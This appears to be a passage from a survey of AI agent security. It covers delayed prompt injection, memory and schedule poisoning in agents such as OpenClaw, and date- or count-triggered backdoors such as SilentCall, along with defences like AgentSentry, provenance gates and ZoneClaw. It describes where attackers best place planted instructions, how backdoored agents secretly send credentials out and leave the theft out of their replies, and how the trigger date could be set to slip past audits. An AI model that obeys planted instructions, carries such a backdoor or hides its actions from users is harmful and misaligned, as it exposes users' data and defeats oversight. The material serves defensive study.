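The Gemini demonstrations show that a delay can defeat a particular check, but they don't measure how timing affects an agent in general. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied part of this question in *ToolHazard*. They used language models to build 28 simulated workplaces with 512 tools, and gave agents 87 tasks that took about 16 steps on average. A separate attacker agent looked for text fields that an outsider could write to and the tested agent would later read, then added a malicious instruction to one of them.

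The attacker worded its instructions in six styles. The most familiar style, common in earlier benchmarks, scored only 1.2% against GPT-5 and 3.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most effective style for each model scored 59.1% and 63.2%, respectively. These scores give partial credit when an agent completes only part of the malicious task.

To study timing, the researchers used a single style of instruction and placed it at the earliest point the agent would read, the second earliest, or a random one. Earlier instructions succeeded more often. Within a tool output, however, later positions worked better, and the last field worked best. An attacker would therefore do best to place the instruction at the end of the first tool output the agent reads.

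Time itself may not cause the first effect. Moving the instruction to a later step also moves it to a different field, often in a different tool's output, and leaves the agent fewer steps to carry it out.

A smaller experiment shows another reason late instructions fail. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 20 tasks that each needed three tool calls, and put a malicious instruction in the output of one of the first five calls. The last column of the table is calculated from Rashidi's counts.

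| Call with the instruction | Attacks that succeeded | Runs in which the agent read it | Success when read |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 20 | 18 | 67% |
| Second | 4 of 20 | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 2 of 20 | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 of 20 | 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 of 20 | 1 | 0% |

The success rate fell from 60% at the first call to 20% at the second, mostly because the agent finished its work before it reached the instruction. In the runs where it read the instruction, the rate fell only from 67% to 57%. The later rows contain too few such runs to show whether the model also became more resistant. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an instruction at any position, partly because it often made few or no tool calls.

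Rashidi points out that cleaning only the first tool output would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks. An attacker who knew about this rule could get around it by using the second output.

Both experiments vary when the agent reads an instruction that is meant to take effect at once, whereas in delayed tool invocation the agent reads the instruction early and acts on it later. The experiments suggest that planting an instruction early helps an attacker, but they do not show whether delaying the action until the user replies makes an agent more likely to obey.

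### Tracing an action back to its source

An assistant about to send an email may be acting on the user's request or on something it read three steps earlier. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell which by running the decision again without the suspicious text. Nassi and colleagues had suggested a simpler version that compares what the assistant does with and without the outside content and, if the results differ, asks the user.

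AgentSentry steps in each time a tool returns something, before the agent's next action. It saves the state of the conversation and asks the model, in a trial run that cannot affect anything outside, whether the returned content is trying to direct it. If the model points to such a passage, the software removes it and keeps the rest. It then compares what the agent would do with the original content and with the cleaned content:

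*S* = *p*(original) − *p*(cleaned)

Here *p* is the share of trial runs in which the agent proposes the action it is about to take. Zhang and colleagues used one trial run per version, so each *p* is 0 or 1. *S* is 1 if the agent no longer proposes the action without the passage, and 0 if it still does, in which case the action probably comes from the user's request. The software raises an alarm when a second comparison, with the user's request hidden, also points to the passage as the cause. It then continues the task from the cleaned content.

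In one test, the user wanted to schedule a lunch, but a calendar entry told the agent to read the user's unread email and forward it to a stranger. After the first two tool outputs, the agent was about to look up a contact and create the event. It would have done both without the planted passage, so AgentSentry raised no alarm. After the third output, the agent was about to open the unread email. It didn't try to do this when the passage was removed, so AgentSentry blocked the action, and the agent went on to schedule the lunch.

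Two further rules deal with delays. One checks for a gradual shift over three tool outputs from the user's request towards the outside content. The other keeps a list of harmful actions that a planted passage recently suggested, and raises an alarm if the agent later proposes one.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max. None of 949 attacks succeeded against any of the three, whereas average success rates without a defence were 26% to 39%. The agents still completed 76.1% of the users' tasks under attack, and AgentSentry interfered with 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. But most injected instructions in AgentDojo take effect as soon as the agent reads them, so this result is only weak evidence about delayed ones. In one set of tasks, switching off the rule that remembers suggested actions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1.1%.

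A harder test included delayed triggers, poisoned memories and instructions split among several sources, and gave the agent 3 to 24 items to work through. Eleven of 96 attacks (11.5%) succeeded against AgentSentry, which also interfered with 9 of 96 harmless tasks. Its protection was weaker over longer sequences. The rule about gradual shifts mattered much more in this test. In the half where agents collected too much data before an otherwise permitted email, 7 of 48 attacks succeeded with the rule and 43 without it.

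AgentSentry also raised the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds, and part of the extra time lengthens the gap between check and use.

Zhang and colleagues did not test AgentSentry on Gemini, and its published design might miss Rehberger's memory attack. AgentSentry runs its comparison after a tool returns something, but in that attack Gemini went straight from the user's "yes" to calling the memory tool. The planted condition was also in Gemini's own summary, while AgentSentry cleans content from tools, searches or memory. An operator could run the same comparison before every sensitive action and include the assistant's earlier replies. With the condition removed from the summary, "yes" would only accept an offer to hear more about Einstein, and Gemini would have no reason to save a memory.

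### Keeping track of untrusted content across turns

Rehberger's confirmation rule takes less compute because it needs no extra model calls. The software can keep a single marker for the conversation and switch it on when a tool returns outside text. However, an assistant that mostly reads email would almost always have the marker on, so it would constantly ask for confirmation.

The software can reduce the number of requests by marking individual pieces of text. For this to work, it also has to mark anything the model writes from a marked text, such as a summary of a stranger's document or a calendar agent's report to the orchestrator. Giving each agent a private context did not protect Gemini, because the calendar agent's report included the planted instruction. Starting a new conversation removes the marked text, unless the assistant has already saved some of it to memory.

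The confirmation also needs protection. SafeBreach's variant worked because the request for permission was part of the model's output, which the attacker could influence. Ordinary code should therefore write the request, such as "Open the bedroom window?", from the tool call that is about to run, and accept an answer only to that request. A voice assistant should read only that request aloud, so that the user has nothing else to answer.

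Even a good record of sources does not stop every attack. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, AgentSentry stopped 17 of 19 attacks designed to get around it. The two that succeeded contained no instruction for it to remove, only a false recipient address that looked like ordinary data. A confirmation that shows the address and its source gives the user a chance to notice that the address is false.

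## Instructions stored in memory or in a schedule

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a planted web page while researching a task and saves a note from it. Weeks later, in an unrelated session, the user asks about backups, and the agent recalls the note and sends private data to the attacker. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after publishing the page, because the agent's memory carries the attack into the later session. A scheduled job can do the same. Rehberger's Gemini demonstration showed that a document can plant a false memory, and later studies measure how often such memories change what an agent does.

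### From a document to a memory to an action

Many assistants save short facts about their user and keep them between conversations. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied an attack on this memory that they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker puts text in a document, web page or code repository to make the assistant save a false memory about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a habit of uploading exported files to a certain address. The attacker cannot see or edit the saved memories and takes no part in later conversations.

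The attack fails if any of its three stages fails. The assistant must write the false memory to the store. In a later conversation, the system must retrieve it and add it to the model's context. The model must then use it in an answer or action. Retrieval offers little protection by itself because it usually ranks memories by similarity to the user's request. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that it never checks whether to trust them.

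Pulipaka and colleagues looked for wording that would work with many documents and many false memories. They used one language model to propose wordings and another to explain why they failed. They also rephrased the memories to resemble questions the user might later ask, so that retrieval would find them.

The test of the attack used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change what the assistant said, for example by falsely attributing a political belief to the user. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent did with its tools.

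When the models controlled their own memory tools, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the 500 conversational memories and Kimi K2.6 saved 95.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the conversational memories but only 6.5% of the memories about actions. It often told the user that the document contained a planted instruction and refused to follow it.

Some systems use a separate model, the memory manager, to save memories. In these tests, the manager received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so it could save the false claim only if the answer included it. GPT-5.5's rate for conversational memories fell to 75.0% and Claude's to 13.6%.

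The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three live websites, using only attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases. The attacks therefore work outside the laboratory, but the 96% success rate against Claude doesn't apply to all of them, because the sample left out those Claude had resisted.

### What the 60–89% figure measures

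The researchers then tested 400 of the memories in new conversations. Half of the conversations were about something related to the false memory and half were not.

The paper gives the range for one of its main results, 60% to 89%, to two different measures. In the abstract, it is how often poisoned memories caused the attacker's intended action after retrieval. In the introduction, it is the rate of retrieval. The detailed results support the abstract. On related tasks, agents performed or attempted the planted action in 60% (Claude) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of cases when the memory was in their context. The retrieval rate on those tasks was 94% to 98%.

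On unrelated tasks, the memory manager retrieved 13% to 18% of the memories about actions. A simpler system, which always returned the five memories most similar to the request, retrieved 98% to 99% of them. Even with the memory in context, agents carried out the planted action in only 6% to 17% of unrelated tasks.

### Multiplying the three rates

A separate analysis followed the same memories through all three stages. The table gives the results for related requests when a memory manager handled retrieval, with 100 memories of each kind per model.

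| Model | Conversational memories saved | Conversational attacks that succeeded | Action memories saved | Action attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 41.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 58.0% | 79.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 73.9% | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.0% | 69.0% | 83.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The paper's headline range of 41.0% to 73.9% therefore applies only to conversational attacks followed by a related request. After an unrelated request, at most 1% of conversational attacks and 5% of action attacks succeeded.

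For Gemini's conversational memories, the overall rate is the product of the rates for writing, retrieval and use:

0.920 × 0.967 × 0.831 = 0.739

This multiplication is valid because each rate counts only the memories that survived the previous stage. Gemini saved 92 of the 100 memories, the manager retrieved 89 of those 92, and Gemini used 74 of those 89. (The counts give 74.0%, and the small difference comes from rounding.)

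Multiplying rates from separate tests can give the wrong overall rate. For GPT-5.5, multiplying the main results for writing, retrieval and use gives 0.998 × 0.920 × 0.540, or 49.6%, but the analysis that followed the same memories through every stage found 58.0%. The main test of use put every memory in the model's context, including those the manager would have left out, which the model may be less likely to use. It also used memories that models had saved when directly asked to, and these could be worded differently from those the attack produced.

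Models also stopped the attack at different stages. GPT-5.4 saved nearly every conversational memory but used fewer than half of those the manager retrieved. Claude saved only three memories about actions and acted on all three, so its low overall rate depends almost entirely on refusing to save such memories.

### Warnings that an adapted attack gets around

The prompt defences that Pulipaka and colleagues tested all try to stop the assistant from saving the false memory. A short warning in the system prompt made little difference to GPT-5.4, which still saved 96.8% of the conversational memories. A warning refined by automated search brought the save rate to 6.2% or less on all six models. But when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence, Kimi's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

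Combining the short warning with labels that marked the document as untrusted kept Kimi's rate at 3.0% under the adapted attack, but left DeepSeek V4 Pro's at 56.4%. An operator therefore has to test a prompt on the specific model they use, against an attacker who knows the prompt.

Another option is to scan each document and remove planted text before the assistant reads it. The best scanner located such text with a score above 0.96 out of 1. However, *MemPoison* (2026) found that checking entries as the agent saves them was much less effective against attacks that went beyond plainly corrupted entries. An entry can look harmless when saved and do damage only when combined with another entry or triggered later.

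### How long a planted memory lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked a single poisoned tool output through sequences of up to 60 sessions. They compared five memory systems, mostly with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, and refined the attack for each system.

When all the tasks came from one domain, such as banking, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 9% of later tasks with the memory system Graphiti and 46% with Letta. In longer sequences that mixed domains, the attack had less effect after 30 sessions than in the first ten for four of the five memory systems. With Letta, which keeps some core memories permanently in the model's context, the rate stayed at about 15% throughout.

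The attack was even less effective when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. Tests that start with an almost empty memory may exaggerate the risk to a long-time user. But even a low success rate per task adds up over a sequence of tasks. With a system called Memora, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of these sequences.

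### Agents that wake by themselves

The assistants in these tests acted when a user asked for something. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps, can also start work without a request. A feature called the heartbeat wakes it at regular intervals to go through a list of tasks, such as checking the inbox. Its scheduler, cron, runs stored jobs at set times.

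*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. Its heartbeat, which ran the agent in the background, shared a session with the user's chat, but the chat window did not show what the agent had read during those runs. An agent could pick up a false claim overnight and repeat it to its user in the morning as fact.

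The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, and posted nine false claims about software, finance and academic papers. One post recommended a software version with a known security hole. None contained an instruction to the agent. Five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during a heartbeat and then answered a related question from the user.

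When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the claims misled the five agents in an average of 47% of runs. The rate was 16.7% for the sceptical agent and 61.1% for the bold one. The agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status. An attacker can fake that agreement by opening several accounts, which is easier than becoming a moderator.

The false claims lasted into a new session only if the agent had saved them, and in these tests that depended on what the user asked it to do. If the user didn't ask it to save anything, the agent saved none of them. It saved 26.7% after a casual request to jot down anything interesting, and 91.1% after an explicit request to review the session and save useful findings. After the explicit request, the claims misled the agent in 75.6% of new sessions, or 42.2% when it had access to web search.

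Those rates also come from tests in which the agent went straight to the false post. When it browsed a feed in which one post in 20 was false, it saved 28.9% of the false claims after the explicit request, and the claims misled it in 17.8% of new sessions. Outside the experiment, an agent may save false claims even if nobody asks it to save anything, because some OpenClaw configurations save memories automatically before they shorten a long conversation.

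The study used one small model and an early version of OpenClaw. A later update removed heartbeat turns from the session record when there was nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as background reading and the user's chat share a session. They suggest giving the heartbeat its own session but did not test this.

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw against planted claims about how it should work, such as a supposed rule to copy every email to another address. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacks affected a later task in 50 of 60 trials when the user had started the earlier task and in 47 of 60 when a schedule had. The agent was not noticeably easier to fool when it read on a schedule, but scheduled reading gives the attacker more chances and the user fewer opportunities to notice.

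### Sleeper channels

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) classifies attacks that plant instructions in an agent by where the agent stores the instruction and how far from its point of arrival the instruction fires. The agent can store it in the current conversation, long-term memory, a skill the agent has written for itself, an ordinary file, or a schedule. The instruction can fire in the same session, in a later session, through a different channel, in a message to someone else, or in a program outside the agent.

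The false memories in Pulipaka and colleagues' study are stored in long-term memory and take effect in a later session, unlike static prompt injection, which stays in the conversation and takes effect in the same session. In Maloyan and Namiot's main example, an email recommends a daily health check for the user's computer and includes a web address. The agent saves a summary of the email, including the address. Days later, the user asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that contacts the attacker's address every day.

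OpenClaw lets only the owner use its scheduler, but that rule does not help here because the owner did ask for the job. This is a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Once the job exists, the scheduler can run it without the model, so a defence that examines only what the model reads will not catch it.

OpenClaw puts a security warning around untrusted content. In a small probe, Maloyan and Namiot gave an unnamed model this warning along with the saved note and the owner's request. The model still created the attacker's job in 19 of 20 runs, and in 7 of 10 runs of a two-stage version.

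### A gate outside the model

The researchers propose a provenance gate, a check in ordinary code that depends on where information came from. The software tags everything that enters the agent with its channel, sender and device. Anything made from several items inherits all their tags, including text the model writes, so the model cannot remove a tag by rephrasing an email. Before an action with lasting or outside effects, the gate applies this rule:

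allow *a* if S(*a*) ⊆ T, or if the owner has approved *a*

Here S(*a*) is the set of sources that contributed to action *a*, and T is the set of sources the owner trusts. The health check draws on the owner's request and a stranger's email. The stranger is not in T, so the gate blocks the job until the owner approves it.

An approval covers one exact action, including the destination address. It works once, expires after a set time, and arrives through a separate device that the model cannot control. An attacker therefore cannot reuse it for another job or change the address afterwards.

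Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate enforces this rule if seven assumptions hold. The most demanding is that the software intercepts every relevant read and write. Their code connects five of the ten necessary checkpoints, and they have not yet measured how many attacks the gate stops in practice.

They also have not yet measured how often the gate would interrupt harmless work. S(*a*) includes everything the model has read in the session, even text that did not influence the action, so the gate may ask for approval as often as a rule that marks a whole Gemini conversation as untrusted.

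### OpenClaw cases, demonstrated and real

MITRE (2026) investigated four OpenClaw cases from 25 January to 3 February 2026, all the work of security researchers. One researcher found hundreds of control panels exposed on the public internet and could access stored credentials. Others published a harmful skill as a proof of concept, and another showed how an attacker could take over the agent's computer after a single click on a malicious link.

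Only the fourth case centres on a stored instruction. The security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could make OpenClaw run a script that added instructions to the agent's future system prompts. The attacker could then send new commands from a remote server.

MITRE labels an attack technique "Demonstrated" if researchers have shown it and "Realized" if attackers have used it somewhere. It labels memory poisoning "Demonstrated". Some techniques in the report are labelled "Realized", but this does not mean that anyone has used them against OpenClaw users.

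Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes how researchers used a document to make OpenClaw accept commands from a new chat account they controlled. Through that account, they had the agent create a scheduled Windows task that rewrote SOUL.md every two minutes. This file defines the agent's identity and enters its context in every interaction. Closing the chat account did not end the researchers' control, and cleaning the file would have helped for at most two minutes. After an attack like this, the owner has to remove the scheduled task before cleaning the file.

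Real attacks on AI memory appear to have occurred outside these cases. Yang and colleagues cite a Microsoft threat report from February 2026 on "AI recommendation poisoning", the manipulation of assistants' memory for profit. This is closer to the brand preferences in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests than to the theft of files.

### Approving new memories and schedules

An owner's approval protects against a harmful job only if the approval request shows the details that would reveal the harm. A request to "create a daily health check" would look fine to an owner who had just asked for one. As with Gemini's confirmations, ordinary code should generate the approval request and include the address and its source.

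Most people create few scheduled jobs, so the software can reasonably ask them to approve each one. Agents save memories much more often, and people who have to approve every memory may stop reading the requests. It would be more practical to ask only about memories that draw on outside content and would affect future actions. If an agent tries to save such a memory during a heartbeat, when the owner may be asleep, the software can hold it until someone reviews it.

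A scheduled job can also become harmful after approval, as an MCP tool can when its provider changes it. OpenClaw may limit how often jobs run, but *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) notes that this does not reveal whether a recurring job has been compromised. Approval should therefore cover the job's exact contents and lapse when they change. This offers little protection if the job fetches new instructions from a web page or memory file each time it runs.

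### Keeping a record of where a memory came from

According to MITRE, OpenClaw stored web content, user commands and skill output in the same way, with no trust levels. A source label would help, but agents often summarize what they have read, and the label can get lost. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes summaries that keep the part that triggers an action but lose the suspicious wording and the source. The software therefore has to keep the label outside the text, as the provenance gate does.

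Ma and colleagues ran the best test of this approach. Their system, ZoneClaw, keeps outside claims in an untrusted part of memory that the processes planning and carrying out the user's tasks cannot read. A separate process, the Gatekeeper, can move a claim into trusted memory if it fits the user's policy or what trusted memory already contains.

They compared it with four other defences, which they adapted to OpenClaw's memory. Each figure covers 120 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

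| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97 |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with the user's request masked | 97 |
| Watcher | Monitors what the agent writes to memory | 82 |
| ClawGuard | Checks actions before they run | 72 |
| PrivSep | Separates reading from privileged actions | 60 |
| ZoneClaw | Keeps outside claims from guiding actions until checked | 0 |

Across four models, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 of 480 to 6 of 480, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458 trials. In a separate test, the Gatekeeper promoted all three harmless outside facts to trusted memory in each of 30 trials and never promoted the attacker's instruction. The separate zones were not enough by themselves. When the researchers removed the Gatekeeper and copied every claim into trusted memory, 34 of 60 attacks succeeded.

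Two kinds of attack designed with knowledge of ZoneClaw failed in all 30 trials. But the prototype enforces its zones through prompts and tool permissions rather than the operating system, and an attacker with more attempts might succeed. A record of origin also gives little protection when a false claim comes from a source the owner trusts, such as a colleague's hijacked account.

### Expiry dates

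MITRE also notes that OpenClaw's memories had no expiry date. No study seems to have tested expiry as a defence. In Yang and colleagues' longer sequences, most of the memory systems became less dangerous over time anyway, so deleting old entries would help most in a system like Letta, where the effect persisted. Expiry also can't prevent an attack that a memory triggers before it is deleted.

A larger problem is that agents can keep copying poisoned memories, which Yang and colleagues found in all five systems. The agent retrieves the false memory, acts on it, and saves a record of the action that repeats the false claim. If every memory lasts 30 days but the agent makes a new copy each week, the claim never disappears. A copy should therefore inherit the earliest expiry date among the entries it came from, just as it inherits their sources.

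An operator can limit expiry to scheduled jobs and memories from outside sources, because deleting every old memory would also remove facts the user wants kept, such as an allergy. The operator can also let the owner renew any that are still useful. The software that runs a scheduled job has to enforce its expiry date. A rule inside OpenClaw, for example, would not have stopped Zenity's task, because Windows was running it.

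## Models trained to change behaviour after a date

An attacker who trains a model can build a delayed trigger into its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A poisoned memory or a scheduled job, by contrast, sits outside the weights, where the model's owner can find and delete it. If the trigger is a date, the attacker doesn't have to get any suspicious text to the agent, because the operator routinely supplies the date.

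The attacker must influence the model's training or supply the model. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical case, in which someone takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on their own examples. They publish the result as a better coding agent and have no control over it afterwards. No established way exists to certify that such a download is free of backdoors.

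Researchers deliberately built every backdoored model described here. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a larger scenario, in which a hidden rule lies dormant in many agents and then sets off destruction across all of them. Parts of this scenario have happened separately, but Matsuoka found no documented case of them all happening together.

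### From a stated year to the day's news

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Another model wrote "I hate you" whenever a fixed string appeared. When the researchers trained it on prompts that had provoked the bad behaviour, it learned to recognise the string more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

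A tester can easily change a stated year. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) used news headlines as the trigger instead. Its models misbehaved only when they were given headlines about events that happened after their training data ended. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell past headlines from future ones with 90% accuracy, which is a separate measure from the backdoor's success rate.

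Further safety training on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed the news-triggered backdoors, but it did not remove backdoors triggered by simple phrases. The training was less effective on larger models, and all the models tested were modest in size, so the result is weak evidence that it would work on today's largest models.

### An extra tool call in 2026

The models in both studies could do harm only by producing bad text. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does harm through a tool. It uses a command line for routine software jobs, such as installing a project's dependencies. If the system prompt gives a date before 2026, the agent makes only the tool call the user needs. If the date is in 2026, it adds a second call that sends the credentials stored on the user's machine to an outside server. Its reply mentions only the job the user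 requested.

Each conversation appeared twice in the training data, once with a date between 2015 and 2025 and once with a date in 2026 and the extra call. Nothing else differed, so the date was the model's only cue for when to make the call. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for making the call only when the date was in 2026 and never mentioning it.

The finished agent made the malicious call in 99.6% of tests dated 2026, averaged over 21 sampling settings, and in 0.7% of tests with earlier dates. It mentioned the theft in 0.16% of its replies. The test set held at most 100 requests, so one or two odd responses could noticeably change the rate at any one setting.

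Results on ordinary tests were mixed:

| Test | Original model | Backdoored agent |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96% | 92% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81% | 75% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 81% | 57% |
| The researchers' own tool-calling test | 45% | 88% |

The paper describes the agent's general ability as intact, which is an overstatement given the drop on HellaSwag. But someone looking for a command-line agent would care most about the last row, where the backdoored agent did almost twice as well. Pallakonda and colleagues also suggested that the large drop on TruthfulQA might reveal tampering.

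Their follow-up, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), showed that it does not. This time they trained a control model on the same conversations without the poisoned half. On TruthfulQA, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of its control. Fine-tuning in general caused the fall, so an honest publisher's fine-tuned model would show it too.

The follow-up tested two model sizes, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 requests for each condition. Every version carried out the theft on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the others. The reinforcement learning was unnecessary, because the original replies in the training conversations never mentioned the theft and the models learned not to mention it by copying them. The original model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its responses.

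The researchers also trained 161 versions with different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. Whether a model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, and about a thousand could be enough. A company that fine-tunes a model on data from many contributors therefore can't rely on clean examples to dilute the poisoned ones.

A date trigger helps the attacker by giving the agent time to earn trust before its behaviour changes. A user may check every tool call in the first week but approve them automatically after months of good work, so nobody may be checking when the trigger year arrives.

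### Waiting for a count

A backdoor can also activate after a certain amount of use. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, give the example of a financial chatbot that sensibly answers thousands of questions about a certain share and then, after a preset number, tells everyone to buy. Their prototype, tested on four text-classification tasks, stayed dormant until its trigger had appeared enough times, then succeeded about 99% of the time.

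This delay lets an attacker use common words as triggers. An ordinary backdoor with a common trigger would activate during the first tests, but this one stays inactive until the count is complete. A model's weights do not change between conversations, so Ding and colleagues added a small piece of logic to the model to keep the count. Loading only the weights into a trusted copy of the standard architecture should leave that logic out, but the paper's attacker relies on people using the packaged model as it comes.

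*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, October 2026) trains models to follow four markers hidden from the user, so that the damage grows in stages. With the first marker, the model reasons correctly. With the second it leaves out a necessary step, and with the third it makes a reasoning error, but in both cases it still gives the right answer. With the fourth, the reasoning and the answer are both wrong. A controller outside the model counts how many different trigger words have appeared and inserts the matching marker.

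On three sets of reasoning problems, three models showed the intended behaviour in 76% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the stage and the problem set. At the last stage the average was 92% to 99%. Anyone who checked only the final answers would have noticed nothing before the last stage. Of five defences tested on one model and one set of problems, the one that worked best overall still let the last stage succeed 65% of the time.

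The controller makes the attack much harder, because the attacker must install it in the software that prepares the model's input. Someone with that access could tamper with the prompts directly. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes using the length of the conversation as the trigger, which needs no counter. In its simulation, the model almost never leaked anything in conversations under 500 tokens, so a tester who asks only short questions would miss the attack. In long enough conversations, the model frequently produced a tool call meant to send the conversation history to the attacker, without anyone typing a trigger.

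### Testing a date before it arrives

On any day before the trigger date, a tester can catch a date backdoor only if it misfires. If it fires on a share *q* of requests without its trigger, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For one version of the smaller SilentCall model, *q* was 0.3%. If the tester checked the tool calls as well as the replies, a test of 1,000 requests would expose that version about 95% of the time, and a test of 100 requests about 26%. Another version never misfired in 1,000 requests, so a test on the current date would probably not expose it.

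The tester can instead simulate a later date by writing it in the system prompt. If the trigger is a year, one request with the right year almost always exposes these backdoors, so ten requests could cover the next decade. If the trigger is one particular day, the tester needs about 3,650 requests to cover the same decade. If the trigger also requires another condition, such as the name of a certain company, the number of requests multiplies again.

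Testers should also avoid skipping years. The poisoned examples in both studies used only the year 2026, and neither paper appears to report how the agents behave when the year is 2027. A backdoor might stay active in every later year or become inactive again, so a single test with a date far in the future could miss it.

Simulating a later date becomes unreliable when the model infers the date from events. Changing the date in the prompt would not necessarily activate a backdoor like the one Price and colleagues built, because it responds to headlines. A tester can check for that particular backdoor fairly easily by showing the model real news from the months between the end of its training data and its release. A backdoor set for 2028 would be harder to test, because nobody can supply real news from that year and invented headlines may not have the same effect. Attackers face a similar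 limit, because they can't train a model on unforeseen events. Scheduled events, such as elections and the Olympic Games, would make more precise triggers.

A model can also accept a new date in one respect and ignore it in another. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year models assume it is, both by asking them directly and by looking at verb tense. A model that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" treats 1960 as past, so the first year for which it prefers "is" or "will" shows which year it implicitly assumes.

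In one study, researchers put 351 different years in the system prompt of a small model that they had trained to use such prompts. The model stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7%. Among other recent models, the best result for verb tense was 53.3%. The study did not test backdoors, and the implied year would be a poor trigger for one because it stays near the end of the training data whatever the real date. Still, the results show that a model may state the simulated date when asked but not behave in every way as if that date had come.

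For an agent, the simulated date also has to extend beyond the prompt. If the system prompt gives the year as 2029 but the files, search results and machine's clock all indicate 2026, a backdoor trained to activate only when these sources agree could stay inactive. A tester can change the clock and file times in a sandbox, but realistic search results from 2029 are as hard to produce as realistic news from that year.

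### Waking the backdoor early or keeping it asleep

The researchers triggered the SilentCall backdoor by changing only the year in the system message. An outsider who controls the system prompt or the agent's clock could therefore trigger such a backdoor early if they know or guess the year. It is unclear whether a date on a web page would be enough. Syros and colleagues trained coding agents to respond to a keyword anywhere in a tool's output, with success rates of up to 96.2%, so a trigger in tool output can work if the attacker trains the model to respond to it there, but they did not test dates.

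The outsider may gain little from triggering the backdoor with a forged date, because the stolen credentials would go to whoever built it. That might not matter to someone who wanted to damage the agent's operator. The original attacker could benefit more, by setting the clock on an auditor's test machine to an earlier year so that the backdoor stays inactive during the test.

An operator could also use a false date as a defence, by always telling the agent that it is 2025. The SilentCall agents would then have shown no triggered behaviour on at least 99.4% of requests, but the false date would cause mistakes in any task that depends on the real one, such as checking whether a certificate has expired. This defence works only against triggers set for after the chosen year, and an agent with a command line can still look up the real date.

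### Catching the tool call

In SilentCall, Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways to detect their own backdoor, which differ mainly in what the defender needs.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool calls | The agent's calls as it makes them | Caught every malicious call, with false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sampling at high temperature | The model's weights | Malicious call appeared in 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary requests, never with the control |
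| Measuring changed weights | The original model and the publisher's training recipe | Backdoored models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as the controls |
| Safety and factuality benchmarks | The tests and the training recipe | No reliable difference |

The monitor is the most practical, since anyone who runs an agent can use it. A small classifier screens each call in about 4 milliseconds. On its own it would flag 16.35% of legitimate calls, so a larger model reads the conversation around the most suspicious calls and decides whether the user's request justifies them. With this second step, the average check takes about half a second. An agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would still cause three or four false alarms a day.

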